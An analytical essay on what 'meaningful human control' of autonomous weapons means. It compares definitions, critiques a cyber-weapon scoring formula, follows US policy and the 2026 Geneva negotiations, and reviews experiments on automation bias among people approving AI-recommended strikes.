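The table compares the accounts by applying their definitions to an anti-personnel mine, an air-defence gun in automatic mode whose operator has a few seconds to veto each shot, an officer who hurriedly approves a target that software has chosen, and a drone that carries on after losing its link. The drone has two rows because it matters a great deal whether the operator had picked its target, a truck, before the link was lost. Some of the verdicts are debatable because the authors did not rule on all of these cases themselves.

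| Case | Roff and Moyes | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine that lies in the ground for years | No: the information goes stale and nobody can intervene | Probably not: the soldier cannot know whether later explosions will be lawful | No: it fails tracking, though it may pass tracing | No: it cannot follow a commander's intent |
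| Air-defence gun, seconds to veto | Probably, if the crew use it briefly in surroundings they know | Yes, with good testing and training | Only while speed and course reliably distinguish missiles from airliners | Yes, within set limits |
| Hurried approval of software's target | No, if the officer does not understand why it is a target | No, for the same reason | No, if the officer would approve anything | Possibly, if the target fits the commander's intent |
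| Drone loses link, finishes attack on the operator's truck | Yes, if only seconds remain | Yes, like a homing missile | Yes, unless the relevant facts change | Yes |
| Drone loses link, then picks a truck itself | No | Perhaps, if the commander knew enough about the area | Only if it can respond to the reasons the operator would have had | Yes, if the intent covers it |

A person can understand a weapon without controlling it. A mine is very predictable and transparent, and the officer who ordered the minefield knows what it will do to anyone who steps there, so he could satisfy the tracing condition. But the mine responds only to weight, so it will still explode after the war ends, whether an adult or a child steps on it.

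In the air-defence case, the disagreement is about when the human decision happens. If the decision is whether to veto, the gun probably fails the earlier definitions of meaningful control that Hepworth and colleagues summarise, which include enough time for the operator to understand the information and decide. If the decision is whether to switch on automatic mode, the captain may have had ten minutes to check the radar for civilian aircraft. Article 36 acknowledged in 2013 that defenders of such weapons rely on this kind of advance control over where and for how long the sensors work. Roff and Moyes also allow another system to intervene in time when events are too fast for people. That is practical, but it stretches the idea of human control and helps only if the second system can detect mistakes that the first one missed.

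Under most of the accounts, the gun crew have more control than the officer with the software, even though the officer is in the loop and the crew are only on it. This is because the crew understand what the gun will shoot at, while the officer may not know why the software chose the building. Article 36 (2015) argues that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs him to.

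The fighter pilot also decides quickly and still has meaningful control, so haste alone doesn't disqualify the officer. But the pilot may know that only enemy aircraft are flying in that sector, and he has trained for this one decision. An officer with a list of houses usually lacks a simple fact of that kind. One way to test for tracking is to ask whether he would notice and refuse if the software mistakenly proposed a house full of children. If he would, he and the software together respond to the facts, but if he would approve it like all the others, his approval is only a formality.

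A drone that finishes an attack on a truck its operator chose differs little from a missile, as long as the remaining flight is short. If it has to chase the truck for twenty minutes, the truck may reach a school, and Article 36 holds that a weapon operating for longer may need some way for people to intervene in time. The accounts disagree most about a drone that picks its own truck. Roff and Moyes reject it because no person judged that particular attack, while Hepworth and colleagues could see it as a subordinate showing initiative. Horowitz and Scharre take a position between these two, because a commander who knows that the area contains only military trucks can meet their components in advance, though few commanders have that knowledge about any road.

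### A score of 0.90 with no time to intervene

Some authors would like to replace such arguments with a number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a score for cyber weapons, which are programs that attack computers and the machinery connected to them. It rates five things from 0 to 1: how well the state that deploys the weapon understands it (U), how well it can predict the targets (P), whether it can override the weapon (O), how much time it has to intervene (T), and whether outsiders can audit what happened (A). The total is

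score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A.

The paper describes the weights as illustrative. To pass, a weapon has to reach a threshold that rises with the chance that its targets are civilian. If that chance is 85 percent for the most civilian-looking target, the threshold is 0.875 under the paper's other assumptions.

The operators of a hypothetical weapon understand it completely and can list every computer it will attack. They have a stop button that works day and night, and the weapon records everything for independent reviewers. But each attack is already irreversible when it becomes visible. The weapon scores 1 on everything except time, where it scores 0, so its total is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.90. It passes, although nobody can stop an attack after seeing it. A weapon that scores 0.85 on all five counts totals 0.85 and fails, although its operators have a good chance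 of stopping it.

Adding the parts lets a surplus of one make up for a lack of another. That may be reasonable for price and comfort when someone chooses a car, but not for time and the stop button, because the button is useful only if there is time to press it. The formula still adds the full 0.30 for the button when there is no time.

Nayak and colleagues noticed that a weapon with perfect scores except for 0.60 on override gets 0.88, which also clears the bar. They therefore say that a weapon must pass on each component as well as on the total. The weapon with no time would fail the component test. It would also fail on the total if all its targets were civilian, because the bar then rises to 0.98. However, the treaty language they propose refers only to the total. Under it, a state could escape responsibility for harm if the weapon's score exceeded the bar and the harm came from an action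 outside the weapon's programmed parameters. The 0.90 weapon would meet the first condition.

The flaw does not affect the paper's main result. The paper scores eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states, with totals from 0.19 to 0.66. Every operation fell short on all five components, so none would have passed however the components were combined. But the scores are the paper's estimates from public reports.

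Changing the weights would not solve the problem. With equal weights of 0.20, the weapon with no time would drop to 0.80 and fail, below the passing score of about 0.87. But a weapon with a very unreliable stop button, scoring 0.40 on override and 1 on everything else, would still get 0.88 and pass.

A better fix is to multiply override by time before adding, and give the product their combined weight of 0.40. If either is zero, the weapon loses the full 0.40, so the weapon with no time scores 0.60. Audit should not be part of the product, because a weapon that keeps no records can still be stopped. The missing records would matter later, when investigators tried to determine who was responsible for the attack.

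## How states, militaries and campaigners frame human control

Governments argue over how to word human control and have not tried to score it. Campaigners demand "meaningful human control", American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Geneva expert group's December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026 the group settled on "control and human judgment".

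### Judgment without control

Suppose a ship's captain launches a loitering munition to search an area of sea for enemy radars for an hour. She has studied the shipping there, knows how often the weapon makes mistakes, and has judged the risk acceptable. Half an hour later, a civilian ship with a similar radar enters the area. The captain exercised judgment before the launch, but she has no control now because she cannot call the weapon back.

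The United States prefers the term "human judgment" to "human control". In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, it explained that "appropriate" is a flexible word because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and every battle. It also argued that people can exercise judgment over the use of force without controlling the weapon manually, and that machines can help carry out a commander's intentions. Machines often do help, since a homing missile is more likely to hit the target the pilot chose than an unguided bomb, which the wind can carry into a school. But a captain's good intentions do not protect a civilian ship that is hit by mistake.

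Campaigners want control as well, partly so that somebody can answer for the result. The coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong if control means being able to recall the weapon, since armies already hold gunners' commanders responsible for shells that nobody can recall. It is more convincing if control includes knowing what the weapon will hit.

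The December draft from the GGE on LAWS used both nouns. Its adjective, "context-appropriate", allows for less supervision of a gun on a warship in open sea than of a drone over a market, but leaves open who decides what the context requires. The draft partly made up for this by listing measures that states should take. They should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement, and ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it destroys or disables itself. Because of the "and/or", the captain's munition could meet that last measure by destroying itself at the end of the hour, even if nobody could deactivate it before then.

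| Wording | Must a person approve every attack? | Does it ban any weapon? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Yes for Article 36, though one attack may include several targets; not on every account | Campaigners want to ban weapons that fail it | Nobody, unless states put it in a treaty |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | No | No | The US Defense Department, which can rewrite it |
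| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | No | Not by itself, though the same draft prohibited some uses | Nobody, because it was a draft |
| Control and human judgment | No | Apparently none that the law of war does not already forbid | Nobody so far |

### Directive 3000.09

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon must leave room for human judgment and complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do this must stop or ask the operator before continuing. A drone that lost contact and crossed a ridge to attack vehicles outside its assigned valley would violate this rule.

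Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the official in charge of research for the first and the official in charge of acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the designers have planned realistic tests, that trained operators will have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off, and that lawyers have examined the weapon.

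Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, but they still need testing and legal review. Supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt from the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

The officials therefore approve a type of weapon, and nobody has to approve its individual attacks. A weapon that chooses its own targets can pass both reviews. The process may well stop a badly tested weapon, but it cannot prevent a commander from using a well-tested one in a place it isn't suited to. Preventing that depends on the commander's training and orders, and on the law of war.

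In early June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). It replaced an earlier one, National Security Memorandum-25, and also requires AI systems to be reliable, steerable and controllable. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 directive presumably still applies.

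Critics disagree about how much the policy needs to change. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them, because people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An update could settle, for example, whether a weapon counts as autonomous if its maker has switched off its autonomous functions in software.

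A department can rewrite its own directive without asking Congress, but a statute is harder to change. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House proposed a statute that covered only nuclear weapons. Their bill would have forbidden spending money to let an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control", a phrase borrowed from campaigners, launch a nuclear weapon or select its target. Congress did not pass the bill.

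### "A human is always in the loop"

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure American forces use to choose what to attack. The Pentagon has not released the document, which is unclassified, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy. NDTV carries Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It also suggests that faster wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

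According to NDTV, the doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. It tells forces to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

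The reply and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the reply describes the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the reply is a weak promise, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person in the loop and the official did not specify which decisions are critical. If the critical decision is to approve a search area in the morning, the attacks that afternoon may not need anyone's approval. There is also no person in the loop when an American warship's air-defence gun is in automatic mode, though the official may not have counted the gun's older software as AI.

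Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots, on 30 September 2026. A memo of 30 November sets the timetable, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. If it does not legislate, the memo says, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

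The command is meant to unite all the scattered drone programmes, many of which use remote pilots, although its name suggests weapons that act alone. Its mission, as Vincent quotes it, is mostly about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission does not mention human judgment, so Directive 3000.09 still governs that. Large numbers of drones may make the directive harder to apply. Three officials can review one type of drone carefully, but their approval covers every copy, and a force with ten thousand drones may not have enough officers to think about each attack.

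### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most campaigners do not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that Stop Killer Robots proposes that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the others.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes nearly the same division, except that its first ban covers "unpredictable" weapons. Since 2021 it has also proposed limits for the rest. These weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and should not be used where there are civilians. Users should limit how long, how widely and how often the weapons attack, and a person should be able to intervene. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) bases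 its case largely on the user not knowing what the weapon will hit.

The proposal treats people differently from tanks for a good legal reason. Unlike a tank, a soldier can stop being a lawful target by surrendering, and a sensor that matches heat and movement will probably miss the surrender.

Russia and others object to a new treaty because they consider existing law sufficient. The law already bans weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target and attacks on people who have surrendered. But the existing rules are general. They require feasible precautions without specifying whether a drone may search a road for ten minutes or ten hours. A treaty could set a limit, although one that suits a road near a town might be needlessly strict for the open ocean.

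Under the ban on targeting people, an autonomous weapon could destroy a tank with four men inside but could not shoot one of them as he climbed out. This can look arbitrary, but the ban's defenders can reply that a man climbing out may be giving up, so a person needs to look. The ban is harder to defend when an outnumbered platoon wants automatic guns to hold off infantry at night, in an area that civilians left months ago. It might then cost soldiers' lives, and its supporters have to argue that armies would also use such guns in places they wrongly believed to be empty of civilians.

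A ban on uncontrollable weapons could cover nothing that anybody wants to build. In a 2022 paper, China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, acting without human intervention throughout the task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to qualify, as most readers of the paper assume, adding a stop button would be enough to escape the ban.

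Inspectors would also struggle to tell a permitted drone from a forbidden one if they differed only in software. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye has insisted that nothing in the Geneva text should require states to share source code or training data. A treaty without software inspections would depend on investigations after an attack, leaks, and governments' wish to avoid embarrassment.

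The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines offers some evidence on whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would work without the states that make them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, yet production and trade fell sharply in the following years. But the ban lost its influence on armies that came to expect they would need mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia, which never gave up its mines.

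### The consensus report of 4 September 2026

States began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* recounts that their 2021 review conference ended without agreement on rules, notably because of Russian and American opposition. In 2023 they gave the expert group the more modest task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

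The group met for 30 days over three years. Late in that period, WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 40 states in favour of moving on to negotiations at the start of the March 2026 session and over 70 at the end of it, after a group of African states joined. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, opened the last session by reminding delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

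They officially adopted the report on Friday 4 September, but the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is the best account of how governments understand the text, though it is not an official record. According to the chair, the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Italy's delegate added that they may do so "directly or indirectly". An officer who sets a weapon's limits before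 launch could therefore claim to exercise control indirectly.

Delegates made many cuts to the text during the last week, and Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer refers to ethical considerations or to design and development, and no longer states that weapons should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. At the preparatory meeting, Norway regretted that the group had dropped a requirement for a person to authorise important changes to a weapon's mission and targets. Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the loss of the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which the ICRC had singled out for support in August.

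These losses matter because the deleted words described what makes control possible. A captain can judge beforehand what her munition will do only if it is predictable. If the weapon may change its own target description in flight, she cannot rely on the judgment she made at launch.

The word order may also matter. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates on 1 September to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The adopted phrase, as several delegates quoted it, puts "human" before "judgment" only. A government could read that as allowing software to exercise control as long as a person made the judgments. Nobody at the preparatory meeting defended this reading, and France's delegate spoke of humans exercising control, so it may never matter. The adopted phrase also omitted "meaningful". UNODA,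 the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event from the same week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

Before joining the consensus, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye reads the word "must" in the text as restating duties that states already have. Austria joined the same consensus but told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, so the wording evidently allows both positions.

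### What governments want

Statements at the preparatory meeting, which the United Nations transcript records, show how far apart the governments are on what should come next.

Russia called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state. It saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions, and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia can support human control without giving up any weapon, because a duty is hard to break when each state decides what it requires.

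The United States praised the group for explaining why compliance with the law needs control and human judgment. It asked for several years of further work, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law, but not for a treaty. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing NPR, adds that Washington proposed to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines.

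In a short statement, China supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention and wanted a mandate that everybody could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

Israel stressed that the report does not prejudge the nature of any recommendation and offered to continue the discussion under whatever mandate the parties chose. Its statement did not describe what human control should consist of.

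The United Kingdom warmly welcomed the report and wanted a way forward that could "command broad support". In a 2022 policy on military AI, its Ministry of Defence used its own phrase, opposing weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". Involvement is a weaker standard than control and, like the British promise that Article 36 criticised in 2013, may not rule out any weapon.

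Ukraine did not speak at the preparatory meeting. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based mainly on The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one. Ukraine might benefit from rules that also restrained Russia, but would have reason to fear being the only one to obey them.

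States that wanted a treaty were the largest group. Brazil had spoken for 47 of them the week before, and Algeria for the African parties. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties to the convention in favour of negotiations. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the 128, a majority. Brazil wanted a legally binding protocol. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Norway and Switzerland also wanted binding rules but were willing to combine them with guidelines. The Red Cross's delegate was impatient with talk of renewing the old mandate and said repeatedly that it was finished.

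Some governments took positions in between. France could accept a mandate to negotiate but would settle for less if that won everyone's agreement. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" but did not say whether it should be binding. India asked for more time to deliberate and did not want the talks to stigmatise new technology. Singapore also hoped for binding rules but argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

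### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It objected to the role of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, in the debate. According to IBTimes UK, it wanted them to speak only at the end, and no other state backed the demand. Delegates had to continue informally. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that on Thursday Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

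Campaigners had asked for one year of treaty negotiations, and the Americans for five years of work on guidelines. France sought support for an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. Shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, the states agreed to give the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

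The conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had rejected the verb "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, gives the wording as to elaborate it by consensus. The verb matters because "negotiate" usually implies a treaty, whereas states can also "develop" non-binding guidelines.

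Two years is closer to the campaigners' timetable than to Washington's. Any party that opposes a treaty can still block a binding text in 2028, because the group decides by consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and noted that the path to a binding instrument is still open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have for the first time told the group to produce an instrument, not only elements of one, but have not agreed to make it legally binding.

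Reports differ on who opposed binding rules. All name Russia and most name the United States, though diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said the Russians obstructed the talks deliberately while the Americans looked for a compromise. Antena 3 also listed France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as opponents of a binding law, but NPR listed France and Germany among the states calling for one. Statements from September suggest that France and Germany would have accepted negotiations but did not want to insist on them. Of the six countries, only Türkiye plainly opposed a treaty in that month's statements.

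### Votes in New York

States that want a treaty have far more support at the UN General Assembly, where a single country cannot block a resolution. Each autumn since 2023, the Assembly's disarmament committee has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 161 states in favour in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a text that called for negotiations on rules.

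According to The Straits Times, the five countries that voted against the resolution were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained. The total has barely changed in three years, although the United States went from supporting the first resolution in 2023 to opposing this one.

The Assembly cannot force states to accept rules on weapons, but a majority there can start treaty negotiations without Russia's consent. Supporters of a treaty could also meet outside the UN, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September against leaving the convention, because splitting the talks could deepen divisions. A separate treaty could be much stricter, because its drafters would not need Russia or the United States to agree. It might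 require a person to approve every attack, but it would bind only the states that joined.

### Public opinion

Campaigners also appeal to the public, and they have a legal reason to do so. The December GGE on LAWS draft repeated an old principle that "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers. If most people find killing by machine abhorrent, campaigners can argue that this principle counts against such killing. Lawyers disagree about whether the principle alone can prohibit a weapon.

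Around the end of 2020, the pollster Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. Sixty-one percent opposed it, 21 percent supported it, and the rest were unsure. An earlier Ipsos poll had found the same level of opposition. But most respondents had probably never had to think about an air-defence gun or a radar-hunting drone, and Ipsos did not ask how much human control would change their minds.

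People's answers to polls about autonomous weapons might depend heavily on the alternative. In survey experiments published in 2016, Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to support developing these weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to support using them when that would protect American troops. Opposition in a general poll may therefore not last once a war begins, and a government under attack could find its public more willing than its diplomats to give up human control.

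## Whether human approval of a strike is a real decision

An agreement between governments that a person must approve every attack would protect civilians only if that person could recognise a bad target and reject it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) argue in *Beyond Killer Robots*, as Roff and Moyes do, that having a person formally in the loop is not enough.

### What a real decision requires

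Suppose software flags a house as a possible enemy command post, and a captain has to approve or reject the strike. Her approval is a real decision only if she has four things.

The person approving a strike needs time to examine the evidence. If the file takes five minutes to read and she has twenty seconds, she can only decide whether to trust the software.

An operator approving a strike needs information independent of the software. If the software inferred from phone signals that a building is a command post, and her screen shows only its summary of those signals, she has nothing to check the summary against. She would need information from another source, such as new drone video showing children playing in the yard, rather than a second summary of the same signals.

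The person approving a strike needs competence, which includes knowing what a command post looks like from the air and when the software tends to be wrong.

Finally, the officer approving strikes must be free to say no. Her colonel can pressure her to approve targets without ordering her to. If the colonel asks for a written explanation only when she rejects a target, or praises the officer with the most approvals, she will probably let some doubtful targets through.

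Giving a reviewer more time to study a proposed strike does not make up for a lack of information about it. An outsider also cannot tell from her approval rate whether she is doing her job. If the software is right 98 times in 100, a perfect reviewer approves 98 percent of its proposals, only two percentage points less than a careless reviewer who approves them all.

### Automation bias and unwarranted distrust

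Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. It leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong output, as when a captain approves a strike on a supposed arms depot although the video shows people queuing for bread. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when nobody looks for a clinic near the target because the software usually flags clinics and has not flagged one.

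The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgment. This can also kill people, for example if an officer ignores a correct warning that a building is a school.

Automation bias persists, and may worsen, as software becomes more accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who has checked 200 proposals and found nothing wrong has little reason to look hard at the next one.

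### Reversing a decision to kill on random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking them as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, each half the time. The volunteer could then change her answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

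The researchers ran the experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, the laboratory volunteers reversed their identification 58 percent of the time and the online volunteers 67 percent. When it agreed, hardly anyone changed their answer. In the laboratory, 72 percent of first answers were right, but only 54 percent of final answers were right after the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy reportedly fell from 65 to 41 percent, but the 41 percent looks too low. If the online volunteers had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their final accuracy would have been about 45 percent, and Holbrook and colleagues found that the volunteers reversed wrong answers more often, which would have made it higher.

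The robot's appearance made little difference. Online volunteers reversed 68 percent of their answers when a humanlike robot gave a different answer, and 65 percent when a plain machine gave one in a text box.

The volunteers were less foolish than they appear from these numbers. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but nobody told them it was guessing, and they never learned which answers were right. The online volunteers rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is right 65 percent of the time and believes the robot is right 80 percent of the time should switch when they disagree, because the robot would then be right about two times in three. The frequent disagreement was only a weak clue that the robot was guessing, since a robot that was right 80 percent of the time would still disagree with that person about 41 percent of the time. The volunteers'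 mistake was to believe the robot was good without any evidence.

The experiment also left the volunteers almost no independent information. The image came back without its symbol, so they could check the robot only against their memory. The results are therefore a warning about reviewers who can't check a target themselves, but are less informative about those who can. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their volunteers had no military expertise and that the task does not resemble real targeting.

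### How knowledge of AI changes reliance

Participants in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) could check the advice they were given, at least in the easier rounds. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received advice that was right or wrong at random, and were told it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then change their answer.

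Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it. People with the lowest overall scores had about a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

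The explanation is plausible, but the curve measures only how often people switched answers, whether they gave up a wrong answer for right advice or a right answer for wrong advice. The differences are also modest, and few participants had scores near the top. Because the study compares different people, it doesn't show whether the same person would rely on AI more after a short course and less after a long one.

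In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Those appear to be percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8 percent of the time and the comparison group 18 percent.

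This is the most encouraging result for armed forces so far, but it does not isolate the effect of training. In practice, the cadets had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public sample had identified 52 percent, about the rate expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. The result held after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also all attended one American academy, had chosen a military career, and took the test three years later than the public.

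Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they count as algorithm aversion. This is doubtful because the number of trials they used is almost exactly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The 45 percent therefore probably includes many rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer the participant had already given and the participant kept it, which is not a sign of distrust.

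### Cadets and officers as drone operators

A Belgian group led by Adriana Salatino studied a decision closer to the one that worries critics. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and other people or buildings might be hit. They worked without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards restraint. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult situations. They also reported feeling less responsible when either AI advised them, although an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the difficult situations.

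The drop in felt responsibility may be small. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers to rate their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75 when they decided alone and 69 when an AI advised them. It was 73 when they had fifteen seconds to decide and 71 when they had four. An average of 69 still suggests they felt largely responsible, and the researchers did not test whether those who felt less responsible made worse choices. Participants attacked in 60 percent of the difficult situations, and Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI or the time limit on that rate.

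In *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about a similar task with cadets and officers, the AI's suggestions were sometimes obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it. Time pressure did not increase this effect, which surprised the researchers.

Australian researchers found that image-recognition labels had almost no influence on decisions to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short films in which a stranger approached a soldier. The trainees controlled a gun and were to shoot only if the stranger produced a weapon. Some films had labels like those that image-recognition software puts on a screen, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect, even after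 the researchers blurred the films for the last 27 participants.

Unlike Holbrook's volunteers, these trainees could see the target, which may be why wrong labels did so little harm. But correct labels didn't measurably help either. One man carried an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate that, even in the clear films, trainees held fire only about a third of the time when he wore military clothing. Trainees were usually confident in their decisions even when they were wrong. If people trust their own eyes too much, a correct label won't prevent their mistakes. With only 81 trainees, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the labels in either direction.

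People are also poor judges of how much advice influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), cadets discussed a military dilemma with a robot or a human adviser. Many of those with the robot doubted its moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly, yet its advice did shift choices. Most of the cadets who had changed their minds after one recommendation changed them again after the opposite one, often returning to their original choice. Good arguments may have persuaded some of them, which would not be a failure, but an officer's statement that she decides for herself is weak evidence that she does.

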